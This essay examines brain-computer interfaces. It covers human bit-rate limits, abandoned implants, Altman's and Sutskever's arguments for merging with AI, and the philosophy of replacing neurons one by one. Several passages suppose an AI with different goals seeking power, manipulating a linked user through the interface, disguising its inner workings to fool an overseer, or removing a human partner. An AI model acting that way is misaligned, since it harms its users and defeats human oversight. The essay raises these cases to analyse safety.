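They start with a fast typist, who manages 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 600 characters a minute, or 10 a second. A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If every letter were equally likely, each would carry about 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about one. The typist therefore produces:

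10 characters a second × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

*Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* puts English at 1.0 to 1.5 bits a letter, which would raise the typist to 15 at most. The same conversion, at one bit a character, works for speech and for the implants:

| Means of communication | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Clear spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
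| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Speech implant, everyday use to 2026 | 56 | 4.7 |
| Speech implant, 2024 | 31.6 | 2.6 |
| Typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |

Errors make the implants' true rates somewhat lower, especially in 2023. A better implant could roughly double the speed of the man with ALS before matching a good typist's. Zheng and Meister add that most paralysed people can still speak, and could dictate to a computer without surgery.

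A typist's fingers might limit their speed, so Zheng and Meister also look at tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so someone who memorises it in 5.5 seconds absorbs 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. A record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works out at about 18 bits a second. The senses take in roughly a billion bits a second, but perception in these tasks is about as slow as typing, so the limit seems to lie in the brain.

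Ten bits a second is a round number, and some measurements are well above it. Zheng and Meister themselves list reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and object recognition at 30 to 50. Some of the spread comes from how the bits are counted. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites 39 bits a second for speech measured by its sounds, and about 13 by its words. The rate may not be fixed either, since Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found that it rose with the difficulty of the task. But a ceiling of 50 would weaken Musk's argument almost as much as a ceiling of 10.

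Suppose an AI drafts a 12,000-word contract for the lawyer in one minute, a hundred times as fast as a good typist. If an implant let her express herself twice as fast, the AI would still be fifty times as fast as her. Unless she trusted the contract without reading it, she would also need 50 minutes to read it at 240 words a minute. *Leverage Laws* (2026) puts the most a person can send to a machine at about 20 bits a second, roughly the speed of speech. It suggests there is more room to improve what a machine sends to a person, because a machine can show a diagram instead of prose. Diagrams might help the lawyer a good deal, but she could view them on a screen without an implant.

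### Replies to Zheng and Meister

People might have a stream of thought that runs faster than their behaviour and that no task has captured. Jiang grants that the existing measurements can't rule this out, because they all come from people using a natural body, but doubts that such a stream runs orders of magnitude faster than behaviour. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume while brain rhythms kept nearly the same timing, perhaps because muscles still work at about the same speed.

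A word can be active in someone's brain without being what the person wants to say, so the more a device picks up, the more its user has to approve or reject, which takes time. An AI could use some signals without the user's approval, such as signs of surprise or doubt, to explain itself better. But this would mainly help the AI understand the person, who would still have to follow the AI at human speed.

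Other critics think that Zheng and Meister count too little. The New York Times (2024) quotes the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, who said that including the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found their case for conscious tasks convincing. Their count also omits tone of voice, but this adds relatively little information. *Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus* reports that the man with the speech implant could also mark each word as loud or normal, with 94% accuracy. A choice between two options adds at most one bit a word, which at 56 words a minute is less than one bit a second.

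The best reply comes from Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes implants and so has an interest in the answer. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he calculates that even a crude description of human posture takes about 465 bits a second, if it records which of ten positions each of 14 joint groups is in, ten times a second. He then imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each decision conveys one bit. A blind, paralysed player with a camera and a robot could play by saying "left" or "right", but would miss the seeing, aiming and throwing that make the game fun.

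Angle also points out that a device may need to record a lot to extract a little. A traffic camera takes a detailed picture to get the few characters on a number plate, and an implant needs detailed recordings to find a slow stream of decisions. This is a good argument for high-capacity implants for people who have lost their sight or movement. It is a much weaker argument for Musk's goal of keeping up with AI, which depends on understanding and deciding, because more detailed recording doesn't speed those up. Scientific American quotes another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, who suspects that "no amount of neural engineering" may get round the limit.

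### When the manufacturer stops

Some people with retinal implants have already seen the manufacturer abandon the product. Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, which used 60 electrodes to stimulate the retina based on images from a camera in a pair of glasses. Users saw only flashes and rough shapes, but some valued the implant highly. More than 350 people received an Argus implant. Second Sight stopped making the device in 2019, and in 2020 it ran short of money and laid off most of its staff.

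Strickland and Harris described the consequences in IEEE Spectrum in 2022. Users whose external equipment broke had to look for spare parts elsewhere. Doctors struggled to find out from the company whether a patient could safely have an MRI scan. Removing the implant would have required another operation, so some people kept a nonworking device in their eye. When an AI service closes, the lawyer can move to a competitor the same afternoon, but someone with an implant can't switch so easily. For the man with ALS, losing technical support could mean losing his job and most of his conversation.

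In a trial published in 2025, a retinal implant called PRIMA produced a clinically meaningful improvement in eyesight in 26 of the 32 people tested after a year. Zheng and Meister's description of the attempt to restore sight with retinal implants as "altogether unsuccessful" is therefore out of date, though PRIMA differs in design from the implants they were judging. PRIMA's developer, Pixium Vision, became insolvent before the results appeared, and the project continued because another company, Science Corporation, bought it. When an implant's developer fails, continued support for its users can depend on finding a buyer.

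In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. In it, UNESCO asks states to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, to require explicit consent for the use of neural data, and to make the technology affordable and accessible. It also advises against non-therapeutic use on children, whose brains are still developing, and against using brain data to monitor workers' productivity. The speech implant already has one such protection, a privacy mode in which the researchers record nothing.

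The Recommendation is not binding, so states have to pass their own laws. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. But privacy laws would not have helped Argus users get a broken implant repaired. They needed someone with a legal duty to supply parts, maintain the software and answer their doctors' questions, and money set aside to pay for this if the manufacturer failed.

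## A person joined to an AI by a high-capacity link

No brain implant yet carries more information than speech or typing, and the limit of about ten bits a second suggests that a faster implant might add little. Some people building AI still think that humans may eventually need a high-capacity link, either to avoid conflict with superhuman AI or to stay involved in what it does.

### Altman's argument from conflict

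Altman (2017), in a blog post called *The Merge*, uses the word very broadly. He counts becoming close friends with a chatbot as well as putting electrodes in the brain, and he thinks the merge has already begun, because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds set their moods. His case for going further runs as follows:

1. Unless humans destroy themselves first, someone will build AI that is more intelligent than they are.
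2. Humans and AI will then be like two species that both want to be dominant.
3. Only one species can be dominant.
4. Two species that want something only one can have will come into conflict.
5. A merge would put humans and AI on one team, whose members care about each other's well-being.

He concludes that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario".

An AI will compete for dominance only if it wants dominance, and Altman doesn't explain why it would. Many safety researchers expect very capable systems to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, but developers can try to build systems that don't.

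The argument that a merge would produce a caring team is weaker still. Humans all belong to one species, yet they have fought each other for dominance throughout their history. And if engineers knew how to make an AI care about everyone's well-being, they could presumably do so without joining it to a person.

Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an AI that was part of us would have its motives tied to ours. Supporters of merging sometimes compare it to the way the cortex works alongside the older, emotional parts of the brain. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav replies that the comparison leaves out the worrying feature of AI, that one partner may be far more intelligent than the other and have different goals. niplav also looked for a clear written account of how a merge would make AI safe and found none.

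### Sutskever's argument from participation

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence. He gave a different argument in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He first supposes that the earliest very powerful AIs care about sentient life, so the conflict Altman fears has not happened. Everyone might then live well in the short term on a high income from the state. But political arrangements change and eventually stop working, so Sutskever doesn't think people could rely on this one indefinitely.

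Sutskever then imagines that each person has an AI that earns money for them, argues for their interests in politics and writes a short report on what it has done. The person reads the report and tells the AI to keep going. He says this person "is no longer a participant", which he considers a precarious position. His solution is for people to become part AI through "some kind of Neuralink++". If the link passed on the AI's understanding "wholesale", the person would be fully involved in whatever the AI was dealing with. He says twice that he doesn't like this solution.

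*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem on the scale of a whole society. People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, a government could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself, as some governments that live on oil revenue already can.

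This can happen without any AI rebelling or anyone planning it. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and states face similar pressure from other states. A universal income would keep people fed, but it would make them dependent on the state just as the state stopped needing them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

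According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Anthropic ran about 30,000 agents at a time on its main internal platform, and an automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions. A second automated system picked out about 50 cases a week for people to review. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. Still, the supervisors of those agents are already close to the position of Sutskever's person with the report.

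### What it would take to pass on understanding

Suppose the lawyer's AI reads 4,000 documents and concludes that her client should settle. It can send her that conclusion in one word. If she understood the case as the AI does, she could say, without asking it, how the advice would differ if a witness withdrew or the other side produced a new email. To give her that understanding, the link would have to change a great many of her beliefs about the case and fit them to what she already knows about courts, clients and contracts. It might also have to give her concepts she has never had.

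Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that a screen already carries information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual system absorbs written words very well (*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). To improve on reading, an implant would have to work directly with a person's thoughts, unspoken beliefs and skills, and scientists are a long way from knowing the "data format" in which the brain holds them. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya notes that bonobos take in about as much through their eyes and ears as humans do but don't understand contracts, so more input is clearly not enough.

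Two copies of an AI model can share what one of them has learned, because a number in a given position in the network does the same job in both. Brains don't match up this way, which made the pianist's skill hard to copy, and an AI and a brain have even less in common. The link would therefore need a translator fitted to each person that kept adjusting as the person learned.

The closest experiments so far have sent simple signals between people rather than understanding. In 2019, researchers in the United States linked people in groups of three to play a game like Tetris. Two players could see the whole screen and decided whether a falling block needed turning. The third could not see where the block would land. Electrodes on the first two players' scalps picked up each decision, and a computer passed it to the third as a magnetic pulse to the head, which either did or did not make them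 see a flash of light. The groups got the block right in about 81% of trials. But the third player received only an instruction to turn the block or leave it, and would have been no better at handling the next one alone.

In 2011, a Japanese and American team came closer to implanting a skill. Volunteers lay in a scanner and tried to make a disc on a screen grow, without knowing what controlled it. The disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for stripes at a particular angle. After several days, they had become better at recognising stripes at that angle, though the training had not shown them any. This is good evidence that a machine can guide a brain into learning something without displaying it. But the training took days to improve one very simple visual skill, and the volunteers' own brains had to do the learning.

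### The difference in speed

Even a perfect translator would leave the brain much slower than the AI. Suppose the lawyer's AI runs as 1,000 copies, each producing 100 tokens a second. A token is the unit in which a language model writes, and averages about three-quarters of an English word. The copies together produce:

1,000 copies × 100 tokens a second × 0.75 words a token = 75,000 words a second

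The lawyer reads 240 words a minute, or four a second, so the copies write 18,750 times as fast as she reads. She would need more than five hours to read what they write in one second. For her to keep up by reading summaries, the AI would have to cut every 18,750 words to one, which would reduce a 100,000-word novel to about five words.

These are round numbers, and much of what the copies wrote would be repetitive or useless. Sutskever's link would not send words, but even if it let the lawyer take in a hundred words' worth of understanding in the time she now needs for one, the copies would still be more than 180 times as fast as her. Their owner could also add another thousand copies whenever he liked.

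If every important decision waits until she has understood it, the pair works at the pace of her brain. Otherwise, she is back to reading reports of what the AI has already done.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the maximum speedup when the AI has to wait for the person. Suppose a case used to take 100 hours, and she spent ten of them understanding the position and deciding what to do. Even an AI that did the other 90 hours' work instantly would make the pair only ten times as fast. A link that halved her ten hours would raise the limit to twenty times. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude produces code so quickly that the people who review it have become the constraint.

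The best argument that a person could stay in charge is that this doesn't require following everything the AI does. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in favour of the merge, predicts that each of us will be like the chief executive of a vast organisation, limited mainly by the number and quality of our goals. Executives don't read every email their staff send. People can express about ten bits a second, so choosing one option out of a million, which takes about 20 bits, would take two seconds. That is fast enough to set a direction. People already divide work with AI roughly like this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. niplav suggests building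 this division into the AI, with the machine doing the short-term planning and people with implants doing the long-term planning.

This argument supports human control well but gives little reason to want the link. An executive can set goals in conversation, and the lawyer can set them at a screen. She would find it much harder to know what the options meant and whether the AI had described them honestly. A link might help her understand the options, if it could pass on understanding. It would not help her much in judging the AI's honesty, because the description would still come from the AI.

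A believer in the extended mind might say that the dilemma draws the person's boundary in the wrong place. If the AI's thinking counts as hers, she isn't left out when it outpaces her brain. But her brain would then be a small part of her, and a smaller one each time the AI improved. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, reaches much the same conclusion in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), where he says that such cyborgs would become "basically AI systems". Like Zheng and Meister, he places the bottleneck in human thought.

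### Whether the AI must be trustworthy first

A link that could pass on understanding would have to be capable of changing what a person believes, and an AI with bad aims could use it to manipulate them. People have a lot of practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but niplav observes that evolution did not prepare the brain to resist it at the level of neurons. niplav adds that an AI with different goals would have a reason to get rid of any human partner who could interfere with those goals. Shulman thinks it makes little sense to give an AI that nobody trusts read-write access to human brains, and notes that an AI that did want to help would understand its user perfectly well through speech.

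Engineers could make the link read-only, so that the AI received signals from the brain but sent none back. niplav thinks a person with an implant might be able to follow an AI's reasoning in real time and catch it hiding something. But she would need some way to see that reasoning, and a clever enough AI could manipulate what she saw, for example by making its inner workings look like those of a being in pain. A read-only link also could not deliver the understanding that Sutskever wants from a brain-AI link.

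The AI therefore has to be trustworthy before anyone connects to it. This seriously weakens Altman's argument. He wants a merge to prevent a conflict with AI, but a merge is safe only if the AI isn't seeking conflict. The problem doesn't affect Sutskever's argument, because he assumes from the start that the AI cares about people, and he is worried about what happens afterwards.

A link built with good intentions could still change its user. In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (2026) describes a failure she calls neuroadaptive overfitting, in which an AI-assisted implant improves on short-term signs of success, such as quick acceptance and low effort, while drifting away from the user's lasting goals. The lawyer's link might learn that she approves cautious settlements quickly and hesitates over trials. It would then bring her more cautious settlements, and after some years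 of accepting them she might be more timid than she ever wanted to be. Her approval would no longer be good evidence that the AI was serving her, because the AI had helped to shape it.

Nagarajan proposes that the system should act at once when it is confident and little is at stake, and slow down or hand back control when it is unsure, the stakes are high or the user is tired. This seems sensible for the medical implants she has in mind. But a user competing with faster AIs would lose time whenever the system paused for their judgement.

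### Competition from AIs that work alone

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that humans will compete first with teams of humans and AI, and only later with autonomous AI. People joined to an AI might therefore do very well for a time. niplav explains that this would end once the AI is better at most of the work, because the human would then hold the pair back, as happened in chess. If a link makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the gain disappears the next time the AI doubles in speed or ability. Shulman guesses that the available enhancements would let people keep up for no more than "a few weeks or months".

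Governments could try to stop the race. They might require a joined person's approval for important decisions, so that an AI working alone could not outcompete the pair. Sutskever says capping the power of the strongest AIs would help, though he isn't sure how to do it. But a country that ignored such rules would gain an advantage over countries that followed them. Governments able to enforce the rules everywhere could also require approval from people without links, and then nobody would need surgery to keep a role.

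Sutskever's link helps people know what is going on, which is useful, but it might not restore their influence even if they did keep up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of that influence comes from being needed. If an AI could do the same work without the person joined to it, a government or employer would have no more reason to care about her than before, even if she understood everything it did.

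### Whether a merge would replace humanity

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist" in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026). Torres reads the talk of "one team" as a plan for humans to become digital beings, since a superhuman AI can't become a biological human. On this reading, Altman is offering people a choice between dying out and becoming something no longer human. Torres cites a 2016 interview in which Altman described the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge as uploading our brains into the cloud and said, "I'd love that." Altman later signed up with the start-up Nectome to have his brain digitised after his death.

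The charge fits uploading much better than it fits a link. Someone with an implant still has a human body and brain, and can still have human children. Altman's post also allows for merges as mild as friendship with a chatbot, which Torres says is not a true merge. Whether an upload would count as human depends partly on how "human" is defined, and many people who want to be uploaded care more about whether they would survive than about which species they would belong to.

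Torres is more persuasive about the people who would be left out. Torres thinks most people would not choose to become digital, and the billionaires who controlled the technology would have little reason to offer it to everyone else. Even Hyperdimensional, which hopes the merge succeeds, worries most about the freedom to opt out and doubts that market forces alone would protect it. Joining an AI would become less voluntary as the link improved, and if it were the only way to keep a job or have a say in politics, anyone who refused would lose both.

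### Smarter humans before superhuman AI

Yudkowsky and Soares think the attempt to keep pace with AI is doomed. They compare it to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but nobody could have built one by the time the car arrived. An AI alone could also do whatever a person linked to one did, thousands of times faster.

They do want to make humans more intelligent, but for a different purpose. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, also from their supplement, proposes first shutting down the development of frontier AI, then enhancing researchers who could work out how to build a superhuman AI with the right aims. These researchers would need to be a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, but would not have to match the AI. Above all, they would need to be much better at noticing when their own clever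 ideas were wrong. Medieval alchemists could not tell real knowledge from the feeling of knowledge, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear that today's AI researchers can't either. They prefer enhanced humans to AI assistants because humans come with ordinary human motives, while an AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous.

tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, supports enhancement with what philosophers call a reversal test. Making people less intelligent would not lower the risk of human extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if present intelligence were exactly the best level, so more intelligence probably lowers the risk. The weak point is the claim about less intelligent people. They might have been slower to invent dangerous AI in the first place. niplav raises the same concern about implants, which would help the people making AI more powerful as much as the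 people making it safe.

The proposal is also slow. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* lists research on genetic changes to embryos, gene editing in adult brains and brain-computer interfaces. Shulman doubts that much can be done for adults, because many differences in human ability arise early in brain development. He also says that genetic changes would take decades to have an effect. He sees more promise in emulated brains, which engineers could speed up and copy. One commenter on *We have to upgrade*, the discussion that prompted Shulman's remarks, had begun a neuroscience PhD to work on enhancement. He left when he came to think that enhancement was 50 to 75 years away and that AI would arrive much sooner.

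Yudkowsky and Soares accept most of this. They say it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work, and admit that a small group of enhanced people might try to seize power. They also say the plan can't run alongside AI development, because the researchers would need years or decades. Anthropic has itself called for a way to slow or pause frontier AI. The Next Web describes this as a system covering several laboratories in several countries, since one company stopping alone would only change who was in the lead. If enhancement has to begin with embryos, the pause would have to last until those children had grown up and learned the field.

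## A brain replaced neuron by neuron

A person linked to an AI, however closely, would still think her own thoughts with neurons. Gradual replacement would swap those neurons for artificial ones, a few at a time, until her whole brain was artificial. Nobody can do this yet, and philosophers mostly use the idea to ask whether an artificial brain would be conscious. Whether the patient would still be the same person is a separate question. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that gradual replacement is no better than scan-and-copy at preserving identity.

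### Two versions of the operation

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that no program could think just by being a program, and that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied the same year with a thought experiment in which chips gradually replace someone's brain cells, each chip giving the same outputs as the old cell for the same inputs. The person keeps talking exactly as before. Pylyshyn wrote that if Searle were right, the words would at some point stop meaning anything to the speaker and become noises that the circuits produced. He thought this counted against Searle.

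The roboticist Hans Moravec turned the idea into an operation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, describes it in these steps:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is fully awake. It lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain and measures the chemistry and electrical activity of the top few millimetres.
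2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and runs it on a computer beside the table.
3. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly.
4. The patient gets a button. While they hold it down, electrodes override the tissue and send out the program's signals instead. The patient should feel no difference.
5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the layer, which no longer affects anything.
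6. The hand sinks a little deeper and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty.

The surgeon then lifts out its hand, the old body dies, and the computer gets a new body. *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes another version, in which the surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons instead of layers.

Pylyshyn's patient ends up with a brain made of chips, each doing the work of one cell, while Moravec's ends up as a program on a single computer. Some theories of consciousness treat these outcomes very differently.

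The speed required is extraordinary. A surgeon replacing a million of the brain's 86 billion neurons every second would need:

86,000,000,000 neurons ÷ 1,000,000 a second = 86,000 seconds, or about 24 hours

Replacing the brain's neurons at one per second would take about 2,700 years. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* puts the number of connections in the brain at more than 100 trillion, so a surgeon who replaced every neuron in 24 hours would also have to reproduce over a billion connections per second.

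### Fading qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) uses gradual replacement to defend a form of functionalism. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache hurts. Chalmers claims that a system has the same qualia as a conscious brain if it shares the brain's functional organisation, specified in enough detail to determine everything the brain is disposed to do. He defines functional organisation as the number of parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on the inputs.

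His first argument starts by supposing the opposite:

1. Each chip does exactly what the neuron it replaced did, so at every stage the patient behaves just as they would have with their original brain.
2. Suppose that the patient has no experience at all once every neuron is a chip.
3. Their experience must then have either stopped suddenly or faded along the way.
4. It did not stop suddenly. If it had, a whole field of experience would have depended on one neuron, or even a few molecules, and the known fundamental laws of nature contain no such jumps.
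5. If it faded, then at some stage the patient had faint experiences but was convinced that they were vivid.
6. A conscious person who is rational and paying attention is not so badly wrong about their own experience.
7. The supposition is therefore very probably false, and the silicon brain is conscious.

Chalmers imagines the patient at the halfway stage, whom he calls Joe, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. His reasoning works exactly as it did before the operation. People with a rare form of blindness insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that, unlike Joe, they have damaged reasoning.

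Critics often have a weaker argument in mind than Chalmers's. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as an induction: one chip makes no difference to consciousness, so adding chips one by one never does. Similar reasoning would prove that a heap of sand is still a heap when one grain is left. Chalmers avoids this fault because he allows that there could be intermediate cases, but doubts them on the separate ground of how wrong Joe would have to be about his own experience.

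Chalmers accepts that Joe is logically possible and argues only that the laws of nature probably rule him out. Anyone who accepts the argument must also accept some strange conclusions. Chalmers applies the same reasoning to a brain whose neurons are replaced by tiny people passing messages, and then to one person who does all their jobs and keeps the records on paper. He thinks the experience survives if the causal organisation does. Many people would rather reject one of the premises, but Chalmers points out that it is just as surprising for a lump of neurons to be conscious.

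### Dancing qualia

A silicon brain might be conscious and still have different experiences from the brain it replaced. Joe's kind of error doesn't arise here, since a patient who slowly came to see blue where they once saw red could still be right about how vivid their colours were and which ones differed. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument:

1. Again, each chip does exactly what the old neuron did.
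2. Suppose that the original brain sees red when it looks at an apple and the silicon brain sees blue.
3. Compare the brain at every tenth of the way through the operation. Nobody could get from red to blue in ten steps too small to notice, so at least two neighbouring stages must have noticeably different experiences.
4. These two stages differ only in whether a tenth of the brain or less is neurons or chips. Take the brain at the earlier stage, install the chips as a backup circuit, and add a switch that passes control between the two.
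5. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple changes colour for the patient.
6. The patient can't notice. Their functional organisation is the same in both positions, so they form no new judgement and don't even pause.
7. It is extremely implausible that experience could change so much before an attentive person's eyes without their noticing, so the supposition is very probably false.

Chalmers keeps the switched part small because swapping half the brain might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. He admits the argument can't rule out very slight differences in colour, or differences at the edge of vision where nobody is paying attention. It also doesn't directly cover changes of speed, since a circuit running much faster than the rest of the brain would not work as part of it. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to alter experience. Moravec's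 patient depends on his being right, because once out of the skull, the patient turns a speed control up a thousandfold.

Moravec's button is in effect Chalmers's switch, and pressing it would settle very little. Chalmers says there is no point in doing the experiment because everyone knows the patient would report that nothing had changed. The patient would report this even if the apple had started to look blue to them, because their report depends only on the organisation that both circuits share.

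### Whether the patient would notice

In a 1992 book that Chalmers quotes, Searle described several ways the operation could turn out. The chips might preserve the patient's mental life. They might preserve it but gradually paralyse the patient, leaving them unable to act on their thoughts. Or the patient's experience might shrink while their behaviour stayed normal. In the last case, doctors hold up a red object and the patient wants to cry out that they are going blind, but hears their own voice saying, "I see a red object in front of me."

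In this last case Searle accepts that experience fades but denies that the patient is mistaken about it. The patient knows what is happening but can't say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could produce the patient's horror. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when the patient was enjoying the game, and the chips are doing exactly what the missing neurons would have done. A new belief with no change in the brain's processing would have to belong to something like a soul. This seems right, and it rules out the trapped patient as long as every chip works perfectly. As Chalmers says, paralysis would mean only that the chips had not done the neurons' job.

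The dancing qualia argument is harder to defend against someone who accepts that the patient would be wrong about their own experience, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel does. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), he considers a case in which the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals after the switch as before. If introspection relies on those signals, it could easily miss a real change in experience.

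People usually notice when their experience changes a lot, as Chalmers rightly says, but in all the familiar cases the brain's processing changes too. Someone falling asleep has duller experiences and also reacts more slowly. In the thought experiment the processing stays the same by stipulation, so ordinary life offers no evidence about what would happen to experience. For the argument to work, sceptics must also give weight to what Joe believes about his experience, though they already give none to the reports of the finished robot, which has the same organisation. Chalmers replies that Joe is conscious, whereas the robot, if it has no experience, has nobody inside to be wrong. A sceptic may still doubt that introspection would work normally in a brain half full of chips.

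In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that fading and sudden loss may not be the only possibilities. Experience might depend on brain activity as a whole, so that replacing part of the brain doesn't simply dim part of what the patient feels. If "conscious" is also a vague word, like "bald", there need not be a single neuron whose replacement makes the word stop applying. For some patients there would be no fact about whether they were conscious, but no patient would be clearly conscious and badly mistaken about their own experience. Many philosophers, however, find it hard to imagine a creature for whom there is no fact about whether it feels anything.

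Chalmers's best reply is that the molecules in a living brain already change constantly while its neurons keep doing the same jobs. If experience could change without a change in function, the colours people experience might be switching all the time without anyone noticing. To avoid this conclusion, an opponent has to explain why replacing a neuron with silicon would affect experience when replacing its molecules does not.

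### Whether a chip could do what a neuron does

All of this assumes that each chip does exactly what the neuron did. The philosopher Rosa Cao argued in 2022 that a part's function limits what it can be made of, and that neurons do far more than pass on spikes. They respond to hormones and temperature. They release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through the membranes of nearby cells. They also grow and prune connections and change which of their genes are active. In 2024, Jiang-Xie and colleagues found in mice that the rhythmic firing of neurons during sleep helps push fluid through the brain and wash out waste. A part that did all of this might have to be very much like a neuron.

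Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, adds that besides sending signals from one cell to the next, large groups of neurons produce electrical rhythms that affect how those same neurons fire. He doubts that a conventional computer modeling them would have the same kind of activity.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger goes further in *The Cyborg Myth*, an essay based on a talk he gave in February 2026. He starts with the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced as they rotted until none of the originals remained. A plank has a fixed shape and one job, which the shipbuilder decided. Nobody designed a neuron, and biologists assign functions to it according to what they can measure and what they want to explain. What it does also depends on its history and its neighbours, so Jaeger thinks nobody could list all its functions in advance. In his view, anyone who assumes that only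 spikes matter has mistaken a model of the brain for the brain itself.

Chalmers answered the general objection in 1995. If no chip can match a neuron, a silicon brain never has the same organisation as a living one, so his principle, which covers only systems with the same organisation, remains true. Mogensen likewise notes that the principle is consistent with every conscious system having neurons, if the laws of nature allow nothing else to do what neurons do. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't help someone who hopes to become a computer, because they need the chips to be possible.

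Functionalists can also question how exact the match has to be. The adult cortex loses about one neuron a second, by one well-known estimate, and people don't notice. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard requires only that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, which would let a chip leave out a lot of detail. But nobody knows which of a neuron's activities are noise. For example, slow chemical changes that make no difference within a second may affect a person's mood over a month.

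Jaeger's complaint about maps is weaker against chips in a skull than against a model on a laptop. A map of a river carries no water, but the chips receive real signals and move the patient's real hand. He also objects that each swap takes time and that a living brain can't be shut down for the work, because any interruption would be lethal. Moravec's surgeon deals with much of this by running the program alongside the tissue before handing over control. Some interruptions are also survivable. To repair the aorta, surgeons sometimes cool a patient to around 18°C and stop the circulation for perhaps half an hour. Electrical activity in the cortex stops, yet most patients wake up as the people they were. Jaeger could reply that their cells stayed alive throughout, which is true, but his objection would then rest on the importance of living cells rather than on interruption.

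### Whether consciousness needs life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that living cells do matter. He defines biological naturalism as the idea that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He mainly argues against computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness.

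A computation in the standard sense, which Alan Turing defined in 1936, applies a finite set of rules to a finite set of symbols. The order of the steps matters but their timing doesn't, so a program paused for an hour between two steps would still perform the same computation. In a brain, exact timing may matter a great deal, and so may continuous electromagnetic fields and chemicals that drift between cells. A digital computer can generally only approximate these. Other functions, such as digestion and metabolism, require a particular material. Seth therefore thinks that a mind could depend on what the brain does, as functionalists believe, without depending on computation.

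He proposes that experience arises from the brain's work of keeping the body alive, by predicting and regulating things like heartbeat and blood chemistry. A chip does not have to keep itself alive. This gives him a possible answer to Chalmers's question about molecules, because a neuron is still alive after one of its molecules is replaced, but a chip that replaces the whole neuron is not alive.

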